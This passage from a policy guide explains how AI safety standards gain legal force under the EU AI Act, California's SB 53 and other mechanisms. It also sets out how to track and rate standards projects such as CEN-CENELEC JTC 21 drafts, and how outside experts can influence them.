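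A standard can be adopted in Europe without being cited under the AI Act. The Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a separate standard, which became EN 18286. An improvement to an ISO text therefore might not gain legal effect in the EU. The formula should count the likelihood that a European committee will copy the text only in P (persistence), not again in F.

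### Laws that leave the choice of standard open

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies directly to frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Since January 2026, these companies have had to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

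The law does not list approved standards or define the three categories. A developer could cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a national standard, although it is formally guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk standard ISO/IEC 23894 would count as an international standard, and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports could count as industry best practice.

The duty is also to describe an approach, not to meet any particular standard. A developer could probably satisfy the clause, without making any model safer, by writing that it reviews these documents every year and adopts the parts it considers suitable. A more careful developer might list the requirements it has adopted, explain where it departs from them and name the person responsible. A developer that used no outside standards would be in a weaker position, but could still argue that it had described its approach.

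The clause has more force once a company makes a specific promise. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework to have a yearly outside audit against ISO/IEC 42001, skipping the audit would break the law. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. The company can also remove the promise later, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

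F should therefore be high for a requirement that developers have specifically promised to follow and much lower for a document they only say they consider. An expert might achieve more by persuading a developer to commit to a good existing specification than by spending a year improving one that no framework mentions.

SB 53 also gives standards writers a smaller opportunity. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether lawmakers should update the law's definitions, and it must consider similar thresholds in international standards. A standard that sets a better threshold for identifying dangerous models could therefore affect who has to comply.

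### Buyers, auditors, insurers and courts

A large buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by putting it in a contract. The US Defense Department did this with NIST SP 800-171, a set of controls for protecting sensitive information, which many defence contractors have had to implement since the end of 2017. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to include that framework in its contracts. Frontier developers sell to the US military, so this could become a powerful way to bind them to standards on model security. But the contracts may cover only the systems the department uses, and an instruction from Congress is not evidence that any developer has changed its practice.

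Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which no law required. This is some evidence that a frontier developer will accept an outside audit to reassure customers. It is weak evidence that the standard reduced severe risks, because Anthropic had published its own policy on dangerous capabilities more than a year earlier, and the certificate does not show what the company changed to get it.

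Insurers could charge less to companies that follow a good standard, but many have begun by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which writes model policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion gives a company no reward for following a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, does link insurance to audits against its own standard for AI agents. Even if others copy it, insurance will probably work poorly for the largest risks, because an insurer whose payout is capped at $100 million has no financial reason to distinguish between a $1 billion accident and a $100 billion one.

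In court, a standard can help show what reasonable care required, though in the United States it rarely settles the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. An AI company that follows an industry standard may still be held liable. A claimant can also use a published standard to show that the industry knew about a precaution and considered it practical.

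AI cases have so far done little to test this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, but the parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide what reasonable care required.

Legislators can give standards a clearer role in liability. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, a company that substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI, or another recognised framework, has a defence for violations it discovers through internal review. The law prohibits a fairly narrow set of uses, so the defence has little effect on how a company trains a frontier model.

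The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Complying with a harmonised standard could help a company rebut such a claim, but the directive is too new for there to be evidence of this for AI.

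### A checklist for rating a legal hook

The questions below apply to one duty and one text at a time. If the answer to either of the first two is weak, F should stay low, even if the other answers look strong.

| Question | Strong hook | Weak hook |
|---|---|---|
| Whose duty does the text help to meet? | Frontier developers already have the duty | The duty falls on others, or the law has not passed |
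| Does the link to the text exist yet? | The Commission has cited it, a contract includes it or a developer has promised to follow it | Its supporters expect a link later |
| Which clauses does the link cover? | The clause that the expert wants to change | Other parts of the document |
| What does a developer lose by using another method? | The benefit of a legal presumption, or a major customer | The time it takes to write an explanation |
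| Who can enforce it? | A regulator with staff and fines, or a buyer who can cancel | Only another government, through a trade dispute |
| Has a similar hook changed behaviour before? | Companies changed specific practices because of it | Companies obtained certificates, with no record of what changed |
| Who could remove it? | Only a legislature | The developer itself |

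## Building an inventory of current processes

The checklist for legal hooks applies to one text at a time, so users first need a list of texts. No single register includes them all. The most reliable method is to build a table with one row per project, starting from the committees' work programmes, and then use other sources to add dates, people and missing projects.

### Where to look

The inventory starts with committee work programmes because they include projects that have not yet produced a public draft. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN, CENELEC and ETSI Work Programme* (2025), which covers the standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, has a good layout to copy. It lists each project's committee, work item number, planned reference, last stage reached and deadline for adoption.

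A work programme leaves out anything the committee has not registered. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC postponed registering all JTC 21 proposals not directly linked to the Commission's AI request. The pause was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards. A proposal on another subject could therefore have had supporters and a draft without appearing in the programme.

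Work programmes also don't show who attends meetings. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission told a complainant that JTC 21 shares its minutes with participants but not with the public, for data protection and copyright reasons.

National standards bodies' project pages are the best source for comment deadlines. The German body DIN's page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows that DIN published the draft of EN 18229-3, on human oversight, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN charged at least €105.20 for the draft. The British body, BSI, let people read and comment on the same draft for free on its page, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, which showed four comments.

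It is therefore worth checking several countries before paying for a draft. CEN (2025) told the Commission that 31 national bodies (91%) had online platforms for comments. The Greek body's platform has displayed the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), on quality management, and of ISO/IEC's international draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*.

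Purely national projects are harder to find. DIN (2026) publishes a monthly register of them from across Europe, with the comment deadline for each draft. The register covers every industry, so it helps to search for classification codes that start with 35, the class for information technology.

The AI Standards Hub, a British platform, is convenient for a first search, but it reduces the stages of development to pre-draft, draft and published. It also includes texts only loosely related to AI, such as *Trusted Data Transactions* (2026), a draft on data sharing. McGarr's *National Standards Bodies in the global AI landscape* describes a BSI survey that began with 15 countries, including China, South Korea and the United States, and found only a limited number setting up anything similar. Outside Britain, researchers therefore usually have to search each standards body separately.

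StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports European standards experts, is more useful for finding people. For example, its record for *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a planned technical report, gives an abstract and an expert's name and role, but no stage or dates. The same expert is listed as "convenor" in the records for two other documents. The role is probably a committee position, so it does not identify a document's editor.

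ITU, ISO and IEC also have a joint AI standards exchange database. It is mainly useful for finding ITU texts, which the European committee's programme and most national project pages don't list.

### From stage codes to dates

Most of these registers show a project's progress as a four-digit code, such as 40.20. ISO's *Harmonized Stage Code system (Edition 2)* (1999) set out the principles for these codes so that international, regional and national bodies could exchange information about their projects. ISO has since withdrawn the guide, but the codes remain in use.

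The first two digits give the stage: 10 for proposal, 20 for preparation, 30 for committee, 40 for enquiry, 50 for approval, 60 for publication and 90 for review. The last two show how far the stage has progressed. In ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*, 00 means registration, 20 the start of the main action and 60 its completion. Numbers in the nineties record a decision: 92 means the project returns to an earlier phase, 93 that it repeats the current one, 98 that it is abandoned and 99 that it proceeds. For instance, at 10.99 members have just approved a new project, while at 40.20 they are voting on an enquiry draft.

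Analysts can estimate a draft's publication date by adding up the periods that remain. At stage 40.00, ISO has registered the enquiry draft but voting has not begun. OASIS's *ISO/CS notification*, a notice about a draft on electronic business, gives members eight weeks to translate the text before the usual twelve-week vote. An ISO planning chart allows about 16 more weeks for proofs and publication if the text skips the final vote.

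If an ISO draft reaches stage 40.00 on 4 January 2027, voting would open on 1 March and close on 24 May, and the standard could be published around 13 September. A final vote would delay publication by the time needed to prepare the text and hold the ballot. Standard Norge's Norwegian training course, *Opplæringstrinn II*, gives eight weeks for that ballot, but the rules in force since October 2026 give six, so older guides need checking.

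Earlier stage codes give only a wide range for the enquiry date. ISO (2020) offered committees tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, with 8, 12 or 24 months to produce the enquiry draft, counted from project approval (stage 10.99). ISO normally cancels a project that has not reached enquiry within 30 months. A project approved on 1 March 2026 might therefore reach enquiry between November 2026 and September 2028.

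Official forecasts are often too optimistic. JTC 21's draft on logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does, was due to reach enquiry on 12 February 2025 but reached it on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. A committee's past delays are probably a better guide than its work programme to T, the probability that a text is ready in time.

### What to record

The table shows one row, filled in for that logging draft. Most of the entries come from iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page in an online standards catalogue.

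| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging* |
| Committee | JTC 21, working group 4 (foundational and societal aspects) |
| Stage | 40.20, since 28 May 2026 |
| Next vote | National votes at enquiry, then a formal vote unless the committee chooses direct publication; forecast publication 30 May 2027 |
| Legal hook | AI Act, through standardisation requests M/593 and M/613; not yet cited |
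| Editor | No public name; ask working group 4 or the secretariat at Danish Standards |
| Related texts | EN 18286 (quality management), EN 18228 (risk management), ISO/IEC 24970 (logging) |
| Date checked | June 2026 |

The related texts matter because the draft's references to them make some or all of their content part of its own requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage just as the European text reached enquiry. An expert could still seek changes to the European text, but the content of the international one was already fixed.

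An old row can also be wrong about legal force. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and that the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October. An inventory made in July and never updated would still list the standard as giving no presumption of conformity. Each row therefore needs its own date, and the row above needs another check before anyone acts on it.

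### Cleaning the list

One project can easily end up as three rows in the inventory because sources list it differently. StandICT.eu lists the planned overview of AI Act standards as TR 18347. BSI lists it as a new proposal without a European number, and DIN uses a placeholder with the work item number JT021052. Matching work item numbers would catch some of these duplicates, but BSI's page doesn't show one, so whoever builds the inventory also needs to compare the listed scopes.

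Double counting also happens when one standards body adopts another's text. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is a technical report on the robustness of neural networks that ISO and IEC had published two years earlier, so a researcher who adds up the two committees' lists will count it twice. It should have one row, with both numbers in the identifier field. If a European committee changes an international text before adopting it, two rows make sense because an expert could influence each version separately.

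Some pages go out of date without warning. Genorma's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* shows the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2 as still in development, although the adoption's last recorded event was in January 2023. An iTeh page for the international text lists the status "Published" next to a stage code for the start of approval. When a status and a stage code disagree, the publisher's own catalogue should take precedence.

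Labels can also mislead people who don't know the site. In its online shop, BSI marks the draft on human oversight "Standard", "Current" and "Published", because it has published the draft for comment. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) marks the German edition of draft EN 18228 "Withdrawn" and gives no reason. But the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May, and Luxembourg's national data sheet still listed the project as under development in July. A national body may withdraw its edition of a draft while the European project continues, so a researcher should confirm with the committee before deleting the project's row.

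### A conflict over part 2 of EN 18229

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gives the subject of EN 18229-2 as transparency. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a Serbian page which dates the current stage to January 2026, gives it as accuracy and robustness. In November, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gave both, with accuracy and robustness in the title and transparency in the abstract.

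Earlier and later records make it possible to reconstruct what happened:

| Date | Record | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | German page for part 2, work item JT021047 | Accuracy and robustness |
| March 2026 | Serbian page for part 3 | Transparency and human oversight |
| July 2026 | Luxembourg data sheet, parts 2 and 3 | Transparency; human oversight |
| August 2026 | German pages for parts 4 and 5, both new projects | Accuracy; robustness |

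In May 2025, DIN's title and abstract for part 2 both covered accuracy and robustness, so the Serbian page was once correct. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) shows that transparency was then in part 3. The committee appears to have since divided part 3, moved transparency to part 2, and assigned accuracy to DIN's new part 4 and robustness to its new part 5. StandICT.eu also lists transparency as part 2.

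The Commission's request supports this reading. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the framework addresses five of the request's items: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The five parts now follow that order, so Part 2 is almost certainly about transparency. DIN probably updated the abstract but not the title.

Anyone who trusted the title could prepare comments on robustness for a draft that doesn't cover it, and may have little time to correct the mistake. DIN's edition of part 2 is dated January 2027, but DIN published part 3 in early August, the month before its official date of September 2026. If DIN does the same with part 2, German comments will open in December 2026.

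The work item number, JT021047, stayed the same when the subject changed, so checking it alone would not have exposed the problem. It is safer to compare the number, title and abstract, and to trust the draft's title page over any catalogue. Even the draft can contain errors, since the page headers in part 1 wrongly give its number as 18226-1.

### What earlier counts can and can't tell us

Hennessy and Mügge counted published standards and projects together in three bodies. Portail Qualité later published separate figures for two of them.

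| Body | 1 November 2025 | July 2026, published | July 2026, in development | July 2026, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 82 | 44 | 48 | 92 |
| JTC 21 | 40 | 18 | 35 | 53 |
| ETSI | 56 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The totals from 2025 add up to 178, but Hennessy and Mügge found that about 20 of SC 42's texts overlapped with the European work plan, leaving roughly 158 different texts. They used the committee's website for SC 42 and, for JTC 21, checked its work plan against a dashboard that its chair had published in late 2024. ETSI spreads its AI work over 15 groups, so they searched its catalogue for "Artificial Intelligence", which could miss a standard that uses only "machine learning". They describe all the totals as approximations.

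Their cross-check is worth copying, and so is their habit of stating the date and sources of each count. They studied organisations with a formal role in EU law and left out other bodies, though they acknowledged that ITU produces more standards and that the IEEE has worked on AI for longer. An inventory meant for choosing where to work should include the bodies they left out.

JTC 21's total rose by a third in eight months, compared with 12% for SC 42. The European increase of 13 may not all be new work. The sources may count adopted texts differently, and a committee can raise its total by splitting one project into several, as JTC 21 did with EN 18229. The pause on unrelated proposals also makes a surge of new subjects less likely.

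Having more AI texts also doesn't make a body more important. ETSI had more than JTC 21 in November 2025, but Hennessy and Mügge knew of none that would become a harmonised standard under the AI Act request. JTC 21 had 31. JTC 21's list includes competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, which are unlikely to affect how anyone trains a frontier model.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, took a more informative approach and scored existing standards against the requirements of the draft AI Act. A new inventory could take its columns from a later JRC brief: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each column, a researcher could give a text 0 if it doesn't cover the requirement, 1 if it offers general guidance and 2 if it sets requirements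 that an auditor could check. Two people should score a sample independently, because one might give a broad phrase such as "appropriate testing" a 1 and the other a 2.

Such a grid shows gaps that a count would miss. If ten texts score 1 on cybersecurity and none scores 2, another general guide would add little. The JRC's list covers the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but frontier developers have other duties, so the grid also needs columns for dangerous capabilities, theft of models and loss of control. A high score wouldn't show that developers will follow a text or that an expert can change it.

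### A first filter

The next step is to remove rows with an obvious near-fatal weakness, using only the information in the row, because reading every draft would take too long. The table applies three questions to the 30 entries that Portail Qualité named as major work under development in July, counting a series as one entry.

| Question | Entries removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Can the text contain requirements? | Four technical reports | 26 |
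| Can its content still change? | ISO/IEC 24970, already a final draft | 25 |
| Could its subject plausibly affect severe risks? | Thirteen, on subjects such as computer vision, bias and environmental impact | 12 |

Six of the remaining entries are from JTC 21 and cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The other six, from SC 42, cover functional safety, risks in generative AI, human oversight, conformity assessment schemes, data for reporting incidents, and testing. The new European project on robustness brings the total to 13.

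Experts join working groups rather than individual documents, so texts that the same group writes for the same legal purpose can share a row. Combining the four remaining parts of EN 18229 into one process reduces the list to ten.

Ten is still too many for two committees, because the final list needs room for processes that these registers cover poorly. These include codes of practice, government guidelines and industry consortia's specifications, which often have no stage codes. They can be found by working back from developers' duties and promises, as with any legal hook. The same three questions then apply to each.

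The fourth question for every row is whether a law, a contract or a developer's public promise refers to the text, or to another text that relies on it. All four remaining European rows pass, at least provisionally, because they respond to areas that the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists as part of its request. An SC 42 project should stay only if the researcher can name the text or promise that uses it. If two or three of these projects stay, formal bodies will fill six or seven of the twelve places on the list, leaving five or six for everything else.

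The researcher should keep the rejected rows, with the reason for each rejection, because judging a text by its title is crude. For example, a standard on datasets would probably fail the third question, but it would deserve another look if someone proposed a clause on keeping dangerous biological data out of training.

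## Judging whether an outsider can still change the text

Some drafts that pass the first filter are easier to change than others. For each one, a researcher needs to estimate M, the probability that an expert's effort changes the text, and C, the number of days that effort takes. Both depend on the draft's stage, how the expert can join the process, and who is already involved.

### What can change at each stage

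Members set a standard's scope when they approve the proposal. After that, a working group can reject a comment as out of scope without discussing its merits. For example, a proposal on incident reporting might cover only "harm to users of the system". An expert who later wanted to add incidents during training, when a model has no users, would first have to win a two-thirds vote to widen the scope.

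Definitions also settle early, because drafters build on them. The European Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act partly because the standard's concept of "risk" differs from the Act's, and editing one or two clauses at enquiry would not have fixed that.

Most clauses are developed in the working drafts. From enquiry onwards, successful comments mostly change wording, but a single word can matter a great deal. In ISO and CEN documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so replacing "should test" with "shall test" turns a recommendation into a requirement that an auditor can check. Other members know this, and a company that accepted the recommendation may oppose the requirement.

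| Stage | What an outsider can realistically change | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval of the proposal | Subject and scope | Contact with the proposer, or with the Commission if it is preparing a request |
| Working draft | Whole clauses, tests and definitions | A place in the working group and regular attendance |
| Committee draft | Clauses that several countries dislike | A national body that will submit the comment |
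| Enquiry | Wording and single requirements | Replacement text, preferably with support from several countries |
| Final vote | Only whether the text passes | Enough negative votes |
| After publication | The next edition | Evidence that the current one fails |

Success rates for each stage don't seem to be public, so M is a matter of judgement. Someone with access to a committee's files can estimate it from past comments, because committees record each proposed change and the group's decision. If countries made 200 technical comments on the last draft and the group accepted 30 of them in substance, 15% is a reasonable starting value. M should be lower for a change that companies will resist. The count should exclude editorial corrections, because groups accept most of them without argument.

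### What a late entrant can still do

A late entrant is most useful when offering exact replacement text. If a comment only says that a draft neglects misuse, the group has to work out a remedy, and can easily reply that it has noted the concern. A better comment, which the group could adopt in a few minutes, would ask it to replace "foreseeable use" with "foreseeable use and reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the clause on identifying risks, because Article 9 of the AI Act covers both.

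A national committee decides what to do with each public comment before it can reach the drafters. CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission that the enquiry is open to all interested parties "via the members", meaning the national bodies. It is worth asking the committee's secretary whether a comment went forward, and sending it to a second country if that country's body accepts comments from abroad. Comments may face little competition for attention, since BSI's page for the draft on human oversight showed only four.

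A comment carries more weight when a country might vote against the draft over it. If 30 countries vote, eight negative votes stop an ISO/IEC enquiry draft. One mirror committee can't stop a draft alone, but a working group that expects several objections has a reason to compromise. The compromise may be deleting the disputed passage, so a late entrant should decide in advance whether deletion would be better than the existing wording.

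In Europe, a member state or the European Parliament can still formally object after publication that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. In principle, they could object even to EN 18286, which *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a digest by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes as the first harmonised standard supporting the AI Act. But they would have to show that the standard falls short of the Act's quality management requirements, not just that a stricter standard would make people safer.

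For most finished texts, an outsider's realistic chance to make changes is the next revision. They can prepare by collecting cases in which a company followed the standard and something still went wrong. Committee members may not have this evidence, and it is harder to dismiss than a general worry about advanced AI.

### Routes into the process

| Route | Cost | Waiting time | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
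| National mirror committee | Own time; some national bodies charge a fee | Until the national body accepts the application | Helps decide the national vote; can lead to a place in a working group |
| Liaison organisation | Staff to follow the work | Until the committee approves the liaison | Attends, comments and names experts, but has no vote |
| EU-recognised stakeholder organisation | Own time; EU grants support the organisation | Until the organisation wants another expert | Takes part in working groups, but has no vote |
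| ETSI membership | Annual fee that depends on the type and size of the organisation | Until ETSI admits the applicant | Proposes work, drafts and votes |
| IEEE working group | Usually little for an individual to attend; balloting costs extra | Short, though voting rights depend on attendance | Drafts and, once qualified, votes in the group |
| Public comment | Free, or the price of the draft | Until the enquiry opens | Can comment, but can't make the national committee forward it |
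| Secondment to a body already involved | The expert's salary | Often months | Whatever access the host has, within the host's instructions |
| Supplying a draft or test method | The research and writing | None, if a member agrees to present it | No control over later changes |

For most newcomers the mirror committee is the best default, because it can lead to both the working group and the country's vote. A researcher who has a good test method but no time for meetings may do better to give it to someone who already has a seat. The group needs text it can paste into a draft, including the measurement steps, the conditions for use and the known error rates.

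Secondment suits an organisation that has a specialist to spare but little standing of its own. It could second the specialist to a national authority, for example. The European Commission has repeatedly encouraged these authorities to take part in JTC 21, including through a standards subgroup of the AI Board, where EU countries coordinate their work on the Act.

The four organisations that the EU recognises as representing wider interests give the best evidence of what sustained participation costs. According to the European Commission, they receive these sums in an average year for their standards work in all industries:

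| Organisation | Interest it represents | EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads working group 2, which writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Seems to monitor the work without joining technical discussions |
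| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group and takes part in several working groups |

The grants cover far more than AI, so they don't show how much it costs to influence one standard. ETUC has a more active role than ECOS with less than half the money, which suggests that an organisation's priorities matter as much as its budget. Grant recipients also have a say before drafting begins, because the Commission consults them before it sends a standardisation request.

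Funding has not removed the other obstacles. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found that the four organisations still struggled with the length of the process, a shortage of standards skills, and how European and national bodies are run. They also thought patchy participation at national level reduced their influence in Europe. A safety organisation therefore has reason to build support in several national mirror committees instead of relying on one seat in Brussels.

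Other civil society groups have joined without this official status. The European Commission names 5Rights (a children's rights group), Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit as active participants. None works mainly on catastrophic risks, and the Commission doesn't identify any clause they changed. Their participation shows that outside groups can join, but it is weak evidence that one could get a requirement on dangerous capabilities added to a standard.

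### Do companies dominate JTC 21?

JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, and there is no public record of whom they work for. In *Bias baked in* (January 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 members it counted came from companies or consultancies, and argued that large technology companies were overrepresented.

JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent a questionnaire to the committee's experts in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

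Both results could be right. "Independents" might include consultants with corporate clients, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted as business. The group has asked for consultants to disclose their clients, which would help settle this. The questionnaire's results also depend on who chose to answer, and they are on a password-protected platform, so outsiders can't check the response rate.

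Counting participants may also be the wrong test. If 45 industry experts each give a working group ten hours a week and 55 others each give it three, the others are a majority but supply only 27% of the hours. These figures are invented, but the gap is smaller than the one Roberts and Ziosi's interviewee described. Knowing who wrote the clauses that survived would be more useful for estimating M.

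The European Commission defends a central role for industry because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. This argument is fair, especially for advanced AI, where developers know the most about their own models. But developers also have the most to lose from a strict requirement. An outsider therefore adds the most on questions where company experts know enough to set a strict requirement but have no incentive to do so, such as what test result should stop a release.

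### The Commission's role in working groups

European Commission officials are the other influential group. Seven of them follow JTC 21 as non-voting counsellors. Five work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation, and they attend plenary, working group and task group meetings. The Commission describes their job as explaining the law and helping the experts stay in line with it.

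The Commission says these officials do not draft. Hennessy and Mügge, drawing on policy documents, webinars, observation at conferences and ten interviews, found that the officials play a more active role in discussions. These accounts can both be true if "drafting" means only writing the text, since an official can change a draft by telling the group that the Commission is unlikely to cite a clause.

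The Commission can also steer the committee formally, including through its power over citation. Hennessy and Mügge place its methods on a scale from informal persuasion to legal control, and warn that using them could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. An outsider who succeeds through the Commission shares some of this risk, because experts who feel overruled may resist the change when the standard comes up for revision.

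In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its science service reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The European Commission used a checklist for this review and plans to use it again for the final assessment. Outsiders can apply the same criteria to their own clauses before proposing them:

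- The clause should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Any test should be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance with the legal requirement.
- The clause should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably.
- It should apply to the product's design and properties, not to the company's competence or resources.

The last criterion is a problem for safety, because a company's ability to control a dangerous model depends partly on its staff and budget. The Commission can't apply the criterion rigidly, since it has cited EN 18286, which covers how a company manages quality. But in a standard on logging or accuracy, a clause on the size of the safety team would probably fail it. An expert could instead propose a limit on how long the system may take to alert its operators to a fault, which serves a similar purpose and is easier to test.

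### The Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of working group 2. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. Five officials in that department's AI unit nevertheless have access to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform.

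The group had by then complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry on 26 September by sending the Commission 13 questions in a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the Commission's earlier denial of responsibility for the process seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

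The dispute centres on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court said the Commission must monitor the development of harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the same principles of openness should apply while experts are still writing the text.

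The European Commission disagrees, arguing that a standard has no legal effect before citation, so drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April 2026, Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness.

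The commercial argument has some force for drafts, because standards bodies sell the finished documents. It is much weaker for a list of employers, which is no substitute for a standard. Openness also matters most before a standard is cited, while outsiders can still change its content.

Corporate Europe Observatory also wants rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but the standards bodies could publish members' employers without excluding anyone.

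The inquiry's outcome came on 27 November 2026, when Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, including the role of the organisations that write the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, so outsiders should plan for the existing confidentiality rules until the standards bodies announce new ones.

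Under those rules, experts should not share working documents outside the process. Their code of conduct also tells them that, when they use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes, they should not reveal who else took part or whom those people work for without their consent. A newcomer can therefore learn who opposes a clause but may be unable to name them publicly. People still outside the process can follow ETUC's free newsletter, which reports on the committee's work and refers readers to their national standards body for details of individual projects.

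### Signs that a seat brings no influence

It is a bad sign if the drafting happens in discussions the expert can't join. In October 2025, for example, CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed JTC 21 drafts to a small drafting group, which left ordinary members with less control over the wording. A newcomer can check for this by asking who wrote the last few substantial changes and where they discussed them. If the same three people prepared all the changes between meetings, attending the meetings will achieve little unless one of the three is willing to cooperate.

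The group's replies to comments also show whether an expert can change the substance of the text. If the group accepts an expert's spelling corrections but marks every technical proposal "noted", the expert is only polishing other people's text. The same is true if the group keeps ruling proposals out of scope, or if Commission officials have already said that the subject goes beyond the standardisation request. Better arguments in the working group will not remove either obstacle.

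A national mirror committee may listen politely to an expert's proposal and then leave it out of the national comments, so the expert should ask to see what the country submitted. Papers that regularly arrive a day or two before a decision are another warning sign, especially for a member who has only three days a month for this work.

It helps to set a deadline for gaining some influence before joining. After six months, or 18 days of work at that pace, an expert should have at least a reasoned answer to one technical proposal and support from another delegation. The test is modest because newcomers learn the process slowly, but if an expert waits much longer, the draft may already have reached enquiry.

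## European standards for high-risk AI systems

By December 2026 the Commission had cited only one JTC 21 standard in the Official Journal, on quality management. The two drafts most relevant to serious accidents, on risk management and cybersecurity, had gone to enquiry in May, so a newcomer could probably no longer change much in either.

### The request and the missed deadlines

The European Commission sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, so the Commission had to anticipate its final wording. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one based on the Act as adopted. The new request expires on 28 February 2027 and covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management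 and conformity assessment.

The first eight concern the AI system itself and match requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Quality management concerns the company that provides the system, and conformity assessment concerns how the company proves that it complies. None of the ten deals with the training of general-purpose models.

The first request called for finished standards by 30 April 2025. That month, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) warned of delays and predicted that drafts would go out for public consultation one after another over the summer. The quality management draft went out on 30 October. The risk management draft was due to enter enquiry on 12 February 2025 but did so on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* acknowledges that by late 2025 the Commission was pressing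 for the "long-overdue" standards.

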